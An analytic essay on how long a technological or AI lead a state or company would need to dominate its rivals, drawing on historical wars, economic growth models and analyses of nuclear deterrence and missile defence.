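The fighting in the Balkans later in the 1990s supports Biddle's explanation, but it also fits others. Western aircraft were about as advanced as in the 1991 Gulf War, yet they achieved far less against Serbian forces. Tollast and Watling credit better Serbian training and simple countermeasures, and note that the Serbs had learned from the Gulf War what the aircraft could do. The technological gap had hardly changed, so its length in years would have been a poor predictor of the outcome.

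The Gulf War only weakly supports the thirty-year claim. The coalition was much richer than Iraq and had months to move its forces into position without interference. It also stopped once it had freed Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, so the war shows how quickly an advanced side can destroy an army, but not whether the coalition could have ruled Iraq afterwards.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

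Much weaker sides have outlasted far more advanced opponents. In 1968, North Vietnamese troops besieged Khe Sanh, a US base in Vietnam, for 77 days. American aircraft dropped nearly 99,000 tons of bombs, and American guns fired more than 158,000 shells. The North Vietnamese fired 15,000 to 30,000 shells and had no aircraft there. The United States also scattered sensors that picked up footsteps and voices, and about 200 people studied photographs of the area.

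Tollast and Watling argue that American surveillance equipment at Khe Sanh could not find enough of the enemy under the trees. The Americans held the base, then abandoned it. The North Vietnamese suffered about five times as many deaths as the US Marines in the area, but a division that had fought there was back in action by 1970. On this reading, the American lead in surveillance was large, but not large enough to make the lead in firepower decisive.

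The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and left in 1989 without defeating the resistance. Some Afghan fighters began the war with Martini-Henry rifles, the type the British had carried at Isandlwana a century before. By the end they had European anti-tank missiles and American Stingers, which could shoot down helicopters. Soviet aircraft bombed from higher up to stay out of the Stingers' range. When a reader raised Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases of a lead of more than twenty years, Kokotajlo replied that a technologically advanced superpower had supplied the insurgents. They were behind in most areas but up to date in some of the most important ones.

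This is a good reply for the Soviet war, because nobody could have sent the Afghans modern missiles if the entire world had been thirty years behind the leader. It is less convincing for the American war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021, because the Taliban won without a comparable supply of advanced weapons.

Both wars suggest that a technological lead does not make a country easy to rule, but they are weaker evidence that it cannot defeat a government. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. They spent the next twenty years building a new Afghan state, which collapsed as American troops left. Japan's surrender in 1945 was different because its government remained in place and ordered its soldiers and officials to obey. A dominant state that wants a rival to surrender or close a weapons programme may therefore need to leave the rival's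 government able to enforce the terms.

Ruling without such a government requires cooperation, which weapons alone can't secure. In 1861 there were about 125,000 Britons in India, roughly one for every 2,000 inhabitants. Indians made up most of the army and the administration, and the British had armed and trained many of those soldiers. After the rebellion of 1857 the British kept control of most artillery, so they still wanted a technological lead over their own troops, but they depended far more on Indians' willingness to serve.

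Vietnam and Afghanistan are therefore better evidence about occupation than about a state's ability to defeat its rivals. They matter a great deal if Bostrom's definition is taken literally, because complete world domination would require billions of people to obey. A leading state that only wanted to stop every other state from building advanced weapons might avoid most of the problems of occupation, provided it could threaten governments that controlled their own countries.

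### Ukraine and leads that last for weeks

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its fighters were much better than Ukraine's. They could track Ukrainian planes from farther away and jam their radar and radios. Tollast and Watling believe Ukraine would have lost decisively if the two air forces had fought alone. But Ukraine also had ground-based anti-aircraft missiles. Russia initially suppressed them for long enough to land troops by helicopter deep inside the country. Once Ukraine had reorganised these defences, they kept Russian aircraft out of most of its airspace, even though the missiles were inferior to Russia's.

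Both armies came to rely on drones like those on Kokotajlo's list. He had assumed that a small exploding drone would cost $10,000, so a thousand would cost about as much as a tank. Ukraine was soon making them for less than $1,000 each. Even if only one in a hundred destroyed a tank, the attacker would spend less than $100,000 on drones for each tank destroyed, or about 1% of the tank's price.

Roman Kostenko, who chairs the defence committee of Ukraine's parliament, said in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Ukrainian officials said the country had made more than a million drones steered by live video in 2024, and Russia claimed it could make 4,000 a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year. Drones changed the war more than many people had expected, but neither side gained a lasting lead. If just one side had had drones in 2022, the result might have been closer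 to what Kokotajlo imagined.

New weapons quickly became less effective in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had reduced this to 6%. He said a new weapon in Ukraine was most effective for about two weeks. Both sides have since steered drones through long optical fibres, which radio jamming can't affect, and stretched nets over miles of road to catch enemy drones.

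These are leads in particular devices, which software or a new radio frequency can often counter. They are weak evidence of how long it would take to match a stealth fighter or a nuclear arsenal. But the war does show that an enemy adapts much faster under attack than in peacetime, so a state that measures its lead by its rivals' peacetime pace may overestimate how much time it will have once it attacks.

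Ukraine had almost no navy and still drove much of the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, partly with small unmanned boats full of explosives. According to Tollast and Watling, Ukraine did not have a technological lead here either. Russia had access to the same components and soon built its own boats, and large warships with alert crews could usually defeat the Ukrainian boats. But Russia had to keep ships at sea to blockade Ukraine, which gave Ukraine many chances to attack a ship whose crew was not alert.

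The German tank commander Heinz Guderian complained that the armies of the First World War had sent new weapons to the front a few at a time, which gave the enemy time to prepare. If a weapon is at its best for two weeks and producing enough of them takes a year, the whole stockpile has to be ready before the enemy sees the first one. Stockpiling would have been hard with the atomic bomb, since the United States used its first bombs as soon as they were ready, but it mattered less because no jammer or net could protect a city.

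## Comparing a weapons programme with the growth of the economy

Christiano compared the four-year lead in atomic bombs with the growth of the whole economy, which he said doubled about every twenty years. If a lead is measured by how much the economy grows during it, a lead from the 1940s can be converted into an equivalent lead in a faster-growing economy. In an economy that doubles every *D* years, a lead of *L* years equals *L*/*D* doublings.

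| Lead when the economy doubles every 20 years | Doublings | Growth in output over that time | Same lead if the economy doubles every 5 years | Same lead if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.1 | 7% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 15% | 1 year | 2.4 months |
| 30 years | 1.5 | 183% | 7.5 years | 18 months |

People who could double an economy in a year could presumably also design weapons, build factories and train crews much faster. The leader would then need only months to do what took the United States four years, but its rivals would catch up faster too.

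A participant in the online discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI* argued that the growth of world output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. The participant expected AI that raised growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that raised it to 100%. At 50% a year, the economy doubles every 1.7 years, so 0.2 doublings take about four months.

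The atomic bomb would barely have shown up in measures of economic growth. The Manhattan Project's total spending through the end of 1945 was less than 1% of American output in 1945 alone, and the bomb did nothing for growth.

### Do the figures fit the 1940s?

Christiano's first premise, that making atomic bombs took about four years, depends on the starting date. The American government's Uranium Committee first met in October 1939, almost six years before the first bomb test. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941, three years and nine months before the test, and the army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, just under three years before it. Four years is a fair figure if the count starts with Roosevelt's approval.

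Twenty years is also a reasonable long-run doubling time. It implies growth of 32% over eight years, and by official figures American output grew by about a third between 1941 and 1949, after adjusting for inflation. But it describes neither half of the period well, because output rose by almost half by 1945 and then fell by about 10% by 1949.

The economy grew by nearly 0.6 doublings during the four years of making the bomb, then shrank over the four years of monopoly. Measuring a lead in doublings therefore makes sense only with a long-run growth rate. Christiano's third premise still holds at that rate, though the bomb looks less abrupt when compared with the growth of the wartime economy that built it.

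### Why weapons might not keep pace

Converting leads in this way works only if weapons programmes speed up as much as the economy does. Kokotajlo similarly assumes that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the pace of progress, which he called only a plausible conjecture in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. His evidence is that a thirty-year lead probably became long enough only with the Industrial Revolution. That would fit just as well if the necessary lead had shrunk much less than progress had sped up.

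The atomic monopoly doesn't suggest a close link between economic growth and weapons production either. American economic output fell by a tenth between 1945 and 1949, while the atomic stockpile grew from 2 bombs to 170.

Some steps are hard to speed up. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre. Testing can take even longer, since directly observing whether a missile still works after ten years in a silo takes at least ten years.

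Suppose a weapons programme takes four years, including one year of construction and testing that nobody can shorten. If everything else goes twenty times faster, the other three years shrink to less than two months, but the programme still takes almost fourteen months. Dividing all four years by twenty would give 2.4 months.

This objection has a limit, because an economy could hardly double every year if its factories took four years to build. Growth that fast would require much faster construction but not faster missile tests, so the remaining delays might be mostly military.

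Information technology causes the opposite problem because it can change much faster than the economy, as Christiano cautioned in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. Sytsma cites an estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. A four-year lead is a fifth of an economic doubling, but at that rate it is eight software doublings, a 256-fold difference.

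One of Christiano's readers added that software, unlike bombs, is trivial to mass-produce once somebody has written the code. Another replied that AI would still have to "make atoms move" to do serious harm, and a third said it could do plenty of harm just by moving electrons. If the second reader is right, a state with a lead in software would need factories before it could exploit that lead, and economic growth is again a relevant measure.

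### A threshold that grows

Growth also affects how large a force the leader needs. The earlier formula for the minimum lead had a fixed threshold, *K*, but a rival's armies, factories and air defences normally grow with its economy. Suppose the necessary force is *K* when the leader gets its first working example and doubles every *D* years after that. As before, the leader has a first usable force of *A* after *T* years, and the force its fixed budget can buy doubles every *d* years. The leader reaches the threshold when

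*A* × 2^((*t* − *T*)/*d*) = *K* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for *t* gives:

minimum lead = (log₂(*K*/*A*) + *T*/*d*) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

The denominator is the growth rate of the leader's force minus that of the threshold, in doublings a year. If the leader's force doubles every year and the threshold doubles every twenty years, the leader gains 0.95 doublings a year on the threshold. The table shows the minimum lead for a leader that starts with a sixteenth of the force it needs, with *T* set to zero.

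| Years for the leader's force to double (*d*) | Fixed threshold | Threshold doubles every 20 years | Threshold doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 4.2 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 8 years | 8.9 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 27 years | No lead is long enough |
| 10 | 40 years | 80 years | No lead is long enough |
| 20 | 80 years | No lead is long enough | No lead is long enough |

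Ordinary economic growth has little effect on how long a lead a state needs if its weapon improves quickly. The American stockpile doubled about every eight and a half months between mid-1946 and mid-1949. If *d* is that doubling time, a threshold that doubles every twenty years lengthens the wait by less than 4%. The twenty-year figure is useful for comparing the early years of the bomb with other periods, but it has almost no bearing on whether a four-year lead was enough.

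The leader's budget can grow too. If its economy doubles every *D* years and it spends a constant share on the weapon, its spending grows as fast as its rivals' resources and the original formula still applies. Growth therefore hurts a leader only if its rivals' resources grow faster than its own spending.

Under the formula, leads can be counted exactly in doublings only if *d*, *D* and *T* all change by the same factor. With *d* at two years, *D* at twenty and the production time *T* at two, the leader in the table needs a lead of 11 years. If all three become twenty times shorter, so does the minimum lead, which falls to less than seven months. If *d* and *D* shrink that much but the production time stays at two years, the minimum lead is 2.7 years, almost five times as long. If only the economy speeds up, so that the threshold doubles every year while the weapon still takes two years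 to improve as much, the leader never reaches the threshold.

### Outproducing everyone else

A state could also try to dominate by becoming more productive in general, without any special weapon. A state with a quarter of world output needs to become three times as productive to match everyone else combined. Tripling takes 1.58 doublings, so if productivity doubles every twenty years, the state needs a lead of about 32 years.

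| Starting share of world output | Gain needed to match the rest | Lead if productivity doubles every 20 years | Lead if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 12 years | 7 months |
| 25% | 3 times | 32 years | 19 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 63 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 99 times | 133 years | 6.6 years |

These leads are probably too short, because economies also grow by adding workers and machines. If only half of growth comes from higher productivity, each lead is twice as long.

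Kokotajlo's estimate of thirty years is close to the figure for a state with a quarter of world output. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the estimate is reasonable for a very large state and much too short for a small one. A four-year lead in everything would add only 15% to a state's output, so the state would already need almost 47% of the world total to dominate its rivals. This supports Christiano's view that most technologies would require a far longer lead than the bomb did.

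One of his readers thought that four years of progress in anything important would have decided the Second World War. He wrote that in manufacturing, it would let a country outproduce its enemy two to one. Munitions output grew that fast during the war because factories switched from civilian goods, but general productivity did not.

A small project is in a far worse position than a state. Christiano's 10,000-fold gain for a project with a billion dollars is 13.3 doublings, or 266 years of progress at one doubling every twenty years. World output was around $80 trillion in 2014, when he made the estimate, so even with that gain the project would produce only about an eighth as much as everyone else.

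A participant in Katja Grace's reading group suggested aiming only to match the world's armies, which would be a little easier. World military spending was then about $1.8 trillion a year. Matching it would take an 1,800-fold gain, or 10.8 doublings instead of 13.3. The suggestion makes more sense for a large state. A state with a quarter of world output could outspend every other country's armed forces by devoting about a tenth of its income to its own, without becoming more productive, at least until its rivals rearmed.

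The same participant suggested that a project might steal wealth faster than the world economy grew, or disrupt its opponents' coordination, as the Italian mafia does with the police. Christiano thought theft was more likely to hurt such a project than to help it. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment, so governments would probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets before it could seize theirs.

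He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in what is valuable. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely because the change would have to surprise nearly everyone, since investors who saw it coming would bid up the price of those resources long before it happened.

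### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In ordinary growth, a lead in output doesn't widen by itself. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British economy and both grow at the same rate, the American economy will still be eight times the size in a century. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, asked what would happen if growth kept accelerating. He called his conclusions speculative.

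Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. Davidson thinks this loop could make growth faster and faster, though he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed growth up much. He illustrates it with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before growth reaches some physical limit.

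A note in the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted for discussion relates a lead in output to a lead in years. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

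This works only if each country's growth depends on its own output. When countries trade, the larger bloc grows faster. A United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another, so Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half. The required share is smaller if the opposition is divided. In his equation, a country with 26% could outgrow each of several smaller blocs that refused to trade with one another.

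Davidson thinks the leading country in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73% of the world total. The same gain would give China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and it is much easier to multiply a share of 1% than one of 25%. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or sixty years of growth if output doubles every twenty years.

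An alliance could start with a larger share. The shares Forethought gives for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, but losing any one of them, even Australia, would put the rest below half.

Members of such an alliance might also fear setting a precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could prevent a split.

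### Trade, copying and deterrence

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to work out how to make some of the machines its chip factories depend on. Davidson imagines that a complete break might cut output to a third everywhere. An economy that doubled every twenty years would need 32 years to recover from that, but one that doubled every year would need 19 months. Self-sufficiency would therefore set a fast-growing economy back much less, and a country could also withdraw from trade gradually.

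Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can study its products, read what its companies publish and hire out their own factories to those companies. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might then show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to block many of these profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually determined effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to leave authoritarian countries behind.

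In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers who took months to copy a product would find it obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson objected that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since a copier starts with extra clues. But Kokotajlo was assuming followers with only human engineers or clearly inferior AI, while Davidson was assuming followers that could buy or build AI almost as good as the leader's.

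The most important disagreement is probably over how quickly followers can copy the leader. Economic history can't settle it, because in the past leaders and followers both relied on human engineers. The case for slow copying is strong while only the leader has the better AI, but it weakens as soon as the leader's companies start renting that AI to foreigners.

Suppliers might also take a large share of the gains. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson pointed out that ASML could hold out for a high price, or wait six months and deal with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML or outbid it for its own suppliers. Davidson expected that replacing ASML would still take many months, because its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output. If the economy doubled every few months, the leader could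 lose most of its advantage during such a delay.

They also disagreed about who benefits when a foreign company owns a factory. Davidson said that the host government could tax it. Kokotajlo noted that European colonisers had also built mines, railways and factories abroad, often starting with peaceful trade.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned whether a state that outgrew the rest of the world could dominate it. By his figures, the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. These gaps equal about four and ten doublings, far more than the 1.58 that a state with a quarter of world output needs to match the rest of the world combined.

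Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but answered that a huge economic advantage would bring a huge technological one, which would probably at some point let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. That may be right, but growth would then be a way to pay for a decisive weapon, not a substitute for one. The leader would still need time to develop and build that weapon after its economy had outgrown everyone else's.

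### Space and a single company

Growth on Earth must eventually slow, and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader might avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's energy, its temporary lead would become permanent. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything, because other countries would see what was at stake and might try to stop it.

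Davidson also considered whether one company could outgrow the world. If it began with $1 trillion of factories and robots while everyone else had $400 trillion, it would have to double them 8.6 times to match that. This would take almost nine years if they doubled every year, as he expects soon after AI can do all human work, or about nine months if they doubled every month.

Davidson later thought that a company might have more time to experiment with robots than he had assumed, and better AI to help it. He considered a six-month lead, $250 billion of starting capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and kept getting shorter. The company would need 10.6 doublings in that time, or one every 17 days on average. He still thought the company would probably fail, but he was less confident than before.

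### Decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating and a leader that can keep its technology to itself. In Sytsma's model of two competing economies, a lead can widen without either condition. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead so self-reinforcing that the follower can't restore the balance within a useful time without a large outside shock. Such a lead doesn't by itself give the leader the power to coerce anyone.

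Let *x* be the gap between leader and follower in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it, both measured as logarithms of ratios. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, his equations can be written as:

d*x*/d*t* = −*px* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *qz*

Here *p* and *q* are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, through copying and imitation. *β* measures how much the leader improves its AI by using it more, and *ρ* how much better AI increases its use. With *p* and *q* both positive, the lead grows without limit if

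*βρ* > *pq*

Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.2, so that each gap alone would halve every three and a half years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the lead halves every seven years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, it doubles every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two states. A leader that starts with twice its rival's income therefore has four times its rival's income after seven years, 16 times after 14 and 256 times after 21.

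If AI speeds up its own improvement, *p* can be negative, and the lead then grows even if wider use adds nothing. When hardware is scarce, the lead can also grow because the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres. If the hardware gap would close at rate *r* by itself and *μ* measures how strongly extra income raises hardware investment, the condition for the lead to grow becomes *βμ* > *p*(*r* − *μ*). With *p* and *r* at 0.2 and *μ* at 0.05, *β* has to exceed 0.6, which requires a lot of learning from use.

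Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. He compared economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity with those where it responds slowly. The table shows how often the gap was the kind that closes, and how often the leader had 100 times the follower's income within twenty years.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
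|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start widened the eventual gap but had almost no effect on whether the gap closed. In this model, a lead of any length eventually becomes overwhelming if the feedback is strong enough, but no temporary lead lasts if the feedback is weak. Likewise, in the extended formula, the two growth rates determine whether any lead is long enough.

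The percentages are not estimates of how likely each outcome is. Sytsma sampled the rate at which a quality gap compounds from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50. The rate was therefore positive in about five eighths of the simulations, and in all of those the lead was bound to grow. This choice of range alone produced most of the lasting leads. It also explains most of the extreme ones, since about 78% of the simulations with self-improving AI reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

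The 100-fold gaps took a median of about 10 years to develop when AI improved itself and 14.5 years when it did not, according to Sytsma's shorter account of the results, although the fastest took three. A follower could use those years to respond. Sytsma tested a policy that restricted the leader's research, its hardware and its ability to learn from using AI, starting when the leader had five times the follower's income. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of those with it. A milder policy, which mainly kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap at its strongest in 19% of the cases without self-improving AI and 1% of those with it.

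A follower that poor might be unable to enforce the stronger policy. To restrict chips and factory equipment, the follower must control supplies the leader can't easily get elsewhere, and a leader with five times the income could pay other suppliers to replace them. The simulations apply the restrictions but don't model how the follower would impose them.

The model leaves out alliances, because it has only two economies, and trade in goods, either of which could change the result. Several followers might pool their research and hardware, which would reduce the gap from the start. Cheap imports of the leader's AI products might make a follower richer but less inclined to develop its own. Sytsma also notes that followers might copy faster as the gap grew, since they would have more to gain. The gap could then level off at a large size instead of growing forever.

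He leaves open whether an economic lead of this kind would become military or political power. He treats a 100-fold gap as extreme, but Winter-Levy gives a 1,000-fold gap between the United States and North Korea.

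## How long a lead in AI would have to be

Published estimates of the AI lead a state would need to dominate its rivals range from a few months to several years. They assume different rates of progress in weapons, and some allow no time for building anything. They also differ on what the leader would do about a rival's nuclear weapons, which it could not eliminate just by having a larger economy.

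### The published estimates

In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated that the lead would have to be 0.3 to 3 years, which he scaled down from thirty years in the industrial era. The estimate does not add separate time for production. It assumes that factories and weapons tests speed up along with everything else. It also assumes that the leader has to take over the whole world. Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that a project could keep such a lead.

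Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) compares a lead in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. He thought a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expected a century of military progress in less than ten years, and at ten times the normal speed, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three. He thought a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

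In this scenario, the leading state could destroy a rival's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, without heavy losses. The Gulf War is no evidence that it could destroy the nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none. The war is also weak evidence that it could destroy conventional forces without heavy losses, because Iraqi mistakes helped the coalition so much.

Aschenbrenner also relied on robot factories that would make billions of drones, but these would take longer than the lead he proposed. He suggested that growth could reach tens of percent a year. If the leader's output grew by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, the ratio of the leader's output to its rival's would double in three years and grow tenfold in ten.

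Several works from 2025 discuss when a lead would be enough but don't say how long it must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that beyond some point a leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a small lead would be enough, because very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over today's AI but not over AI only slightly behind. If military strength depends mainly on the number of drones and other weapons, slightly better AI changes little.

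The most detailed recent estimate comes from Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years of production before it could disarm its nuclear rivals. He does not say how large a lead would be sufficient.

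| Estimate | Lead | How fast weapons get better or cheaper | Production time | What the leader must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | 0.3 to 3 years | 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era | Shrinks with everything else | Take over the world |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 1 to 3 years, possibly months | A century of progress in under ten years | Years for robot factories, little for hacking | Destroy a rival's forces, including nuclear ones, with few losses |
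| *Against racing to AGI*, 2025 | "Substantial" | No figure | No figure, but numbers of weapons matter | Undermine nuclear deterrence |
| Pimpale, 2026 | No figure | About ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s | 2 to 5 years | Disarm nuclear rivals without unacceptable damage |

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale uses a different standard from Bostrom's. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. It must also plausibly be willing to do this, so an attack that a democratic government would never order doesn't count as an advantage for that government.

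### Copying software and building weapons

A trained AI model is a large file that takes almost no time to copy, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run. If producing more AI required only copying the file, a decisive lead might be much shorter than with the atomic bomb.

A leading state would already have many of those chips. It could switch data centres from serving customers to weapons research within days, whereas the United States had to build its plutonium reactors from nothing. Building new data centres would be much slower. Aschenbrenner expected the largest future training centre to need 100 gigawatts of power, and he thought power would limit its construction more than chips. He noted that China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. A state that leads in software could therefore have a rival that builds data centres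 faster.

Developing and building the weapons also takes time. Pimpale points out that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that if a fraction *f* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*f*. Military progress that would normally take 20 to 30 years can fit into two or three only if experiments and construction that can't be sped up make up no more than a tenth of the original time. If they make up a quarter, the same progress takes at least five to seven and a half years.

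A cyberattack would avoid most of this delay because its production time would be close to zero. Aschenbrenner thought the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. The attacker would still have to get into the right networks, though, and couldn't be sure the attack would work. A state might also need time to fit a new weapon into its existing forces. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread.

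AI models are easy to copy, which also helps the follower. The stolen description of the plutonium bomb was of little use to the Soviet Union until it had a large reactor, but a state that stole an advanced AI model could start using it at once on whatever chips it had. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a model capable of doing AI research and then use it to rapidly improve its own AI.

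A rival can often get advanced AI without stealing it, because developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download them. Epoch AI found that, in the first months of 2026, the best of these were on average four months behind the best models whose weights companies kept private. So any state with enough chips can have AI about that far behind the best public models, even if it has no AI industry. Companies may have better models that they haven't released, so their real lead could be longer.

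### Missiles, interceptors and cost

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for any of these estimates. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, says a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. It adds that if AI improved gradually, other states could build their own and roughly keep pace.

Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because nuclear missiles cost less to build than to intercept. In his example, each additional missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse. The state with better AI could then strike first and expect its interceptors to stop the few enemy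 missiles that survived.

The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but the tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts for military hardware would only lower the price of an interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile.

Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious on his own evidence, which includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and 21 to 22% on administration and sales. The other 31 to 51% goes on providing products and launches. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs by 68 to 80%.

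Pimpale thinks those costs can fall a lot too, because they include engineers' work and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would also reduce costs. Going from 400 interceptors to 100,000 would cut the labour per unit to about a sixth, at the rate Wright found for aircraft. But a rival without advanced AI could make the same saving on its missiles.

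In the longer version, he proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, $100 billion at $1 million each, and $10 billion at $100,000 each. A superpower could afford either of the two lower totals over several years.

However, stopping one more missile can cost far more than the price of one interceptor. Interceptors in low orbits circle the Earth, so most are out of reach of a given launch site at any moment. If one in twenty is within reach, a state that expects all the missiles to be launched together needs twenty more interceptors for each extra missile. Even at $100,000 each, these cost $2 million, twice as much as the missile.

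### Whether a leader could be certain enough

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think a leader in AI would struggle to be sure of avoiding nuclear retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, they discussed three ways to prevent it. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, prevent the order to fire them, or intercept the missiles. AI might help with each, but they expect rivals to respond, often with cheap measures such as decoys and netting over roads. A rival could use many of these without equally good AI.

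Submarines show how demanding the standard is. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor would probably spoil any meaningful victory. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35%. Raising the chance for each to 99% makes it 90%, and a 99% chance of destroying all ten requires 99.9% for each. In practice the failures might not be independent, since a decoy that works once could work repeatedly.

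Missile defence could make up for some misses, but current systems are far too small. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each of eleven missiles, and each shot's success was independent of the others, it would have a 63% chance of stopping them all. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

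The leading state can't rehearse a disarming strike. Testing malicious software on a rival's command network might look like the start of an attack, and a simulation is only as accurate as the leading state's knowledge of a secret system. Even destroying the command network might not prevent retaliation. Russia has had a system designed to retaliate if its leaders are killed, and British submarines carry sealed letters of instruction from the prime minister.

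How much certainty a leader needs is partly a political question. Winter-Levy said most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that would accept a few nuclear explosions on its territory therefore needs a shorter lead than one that would accept none.

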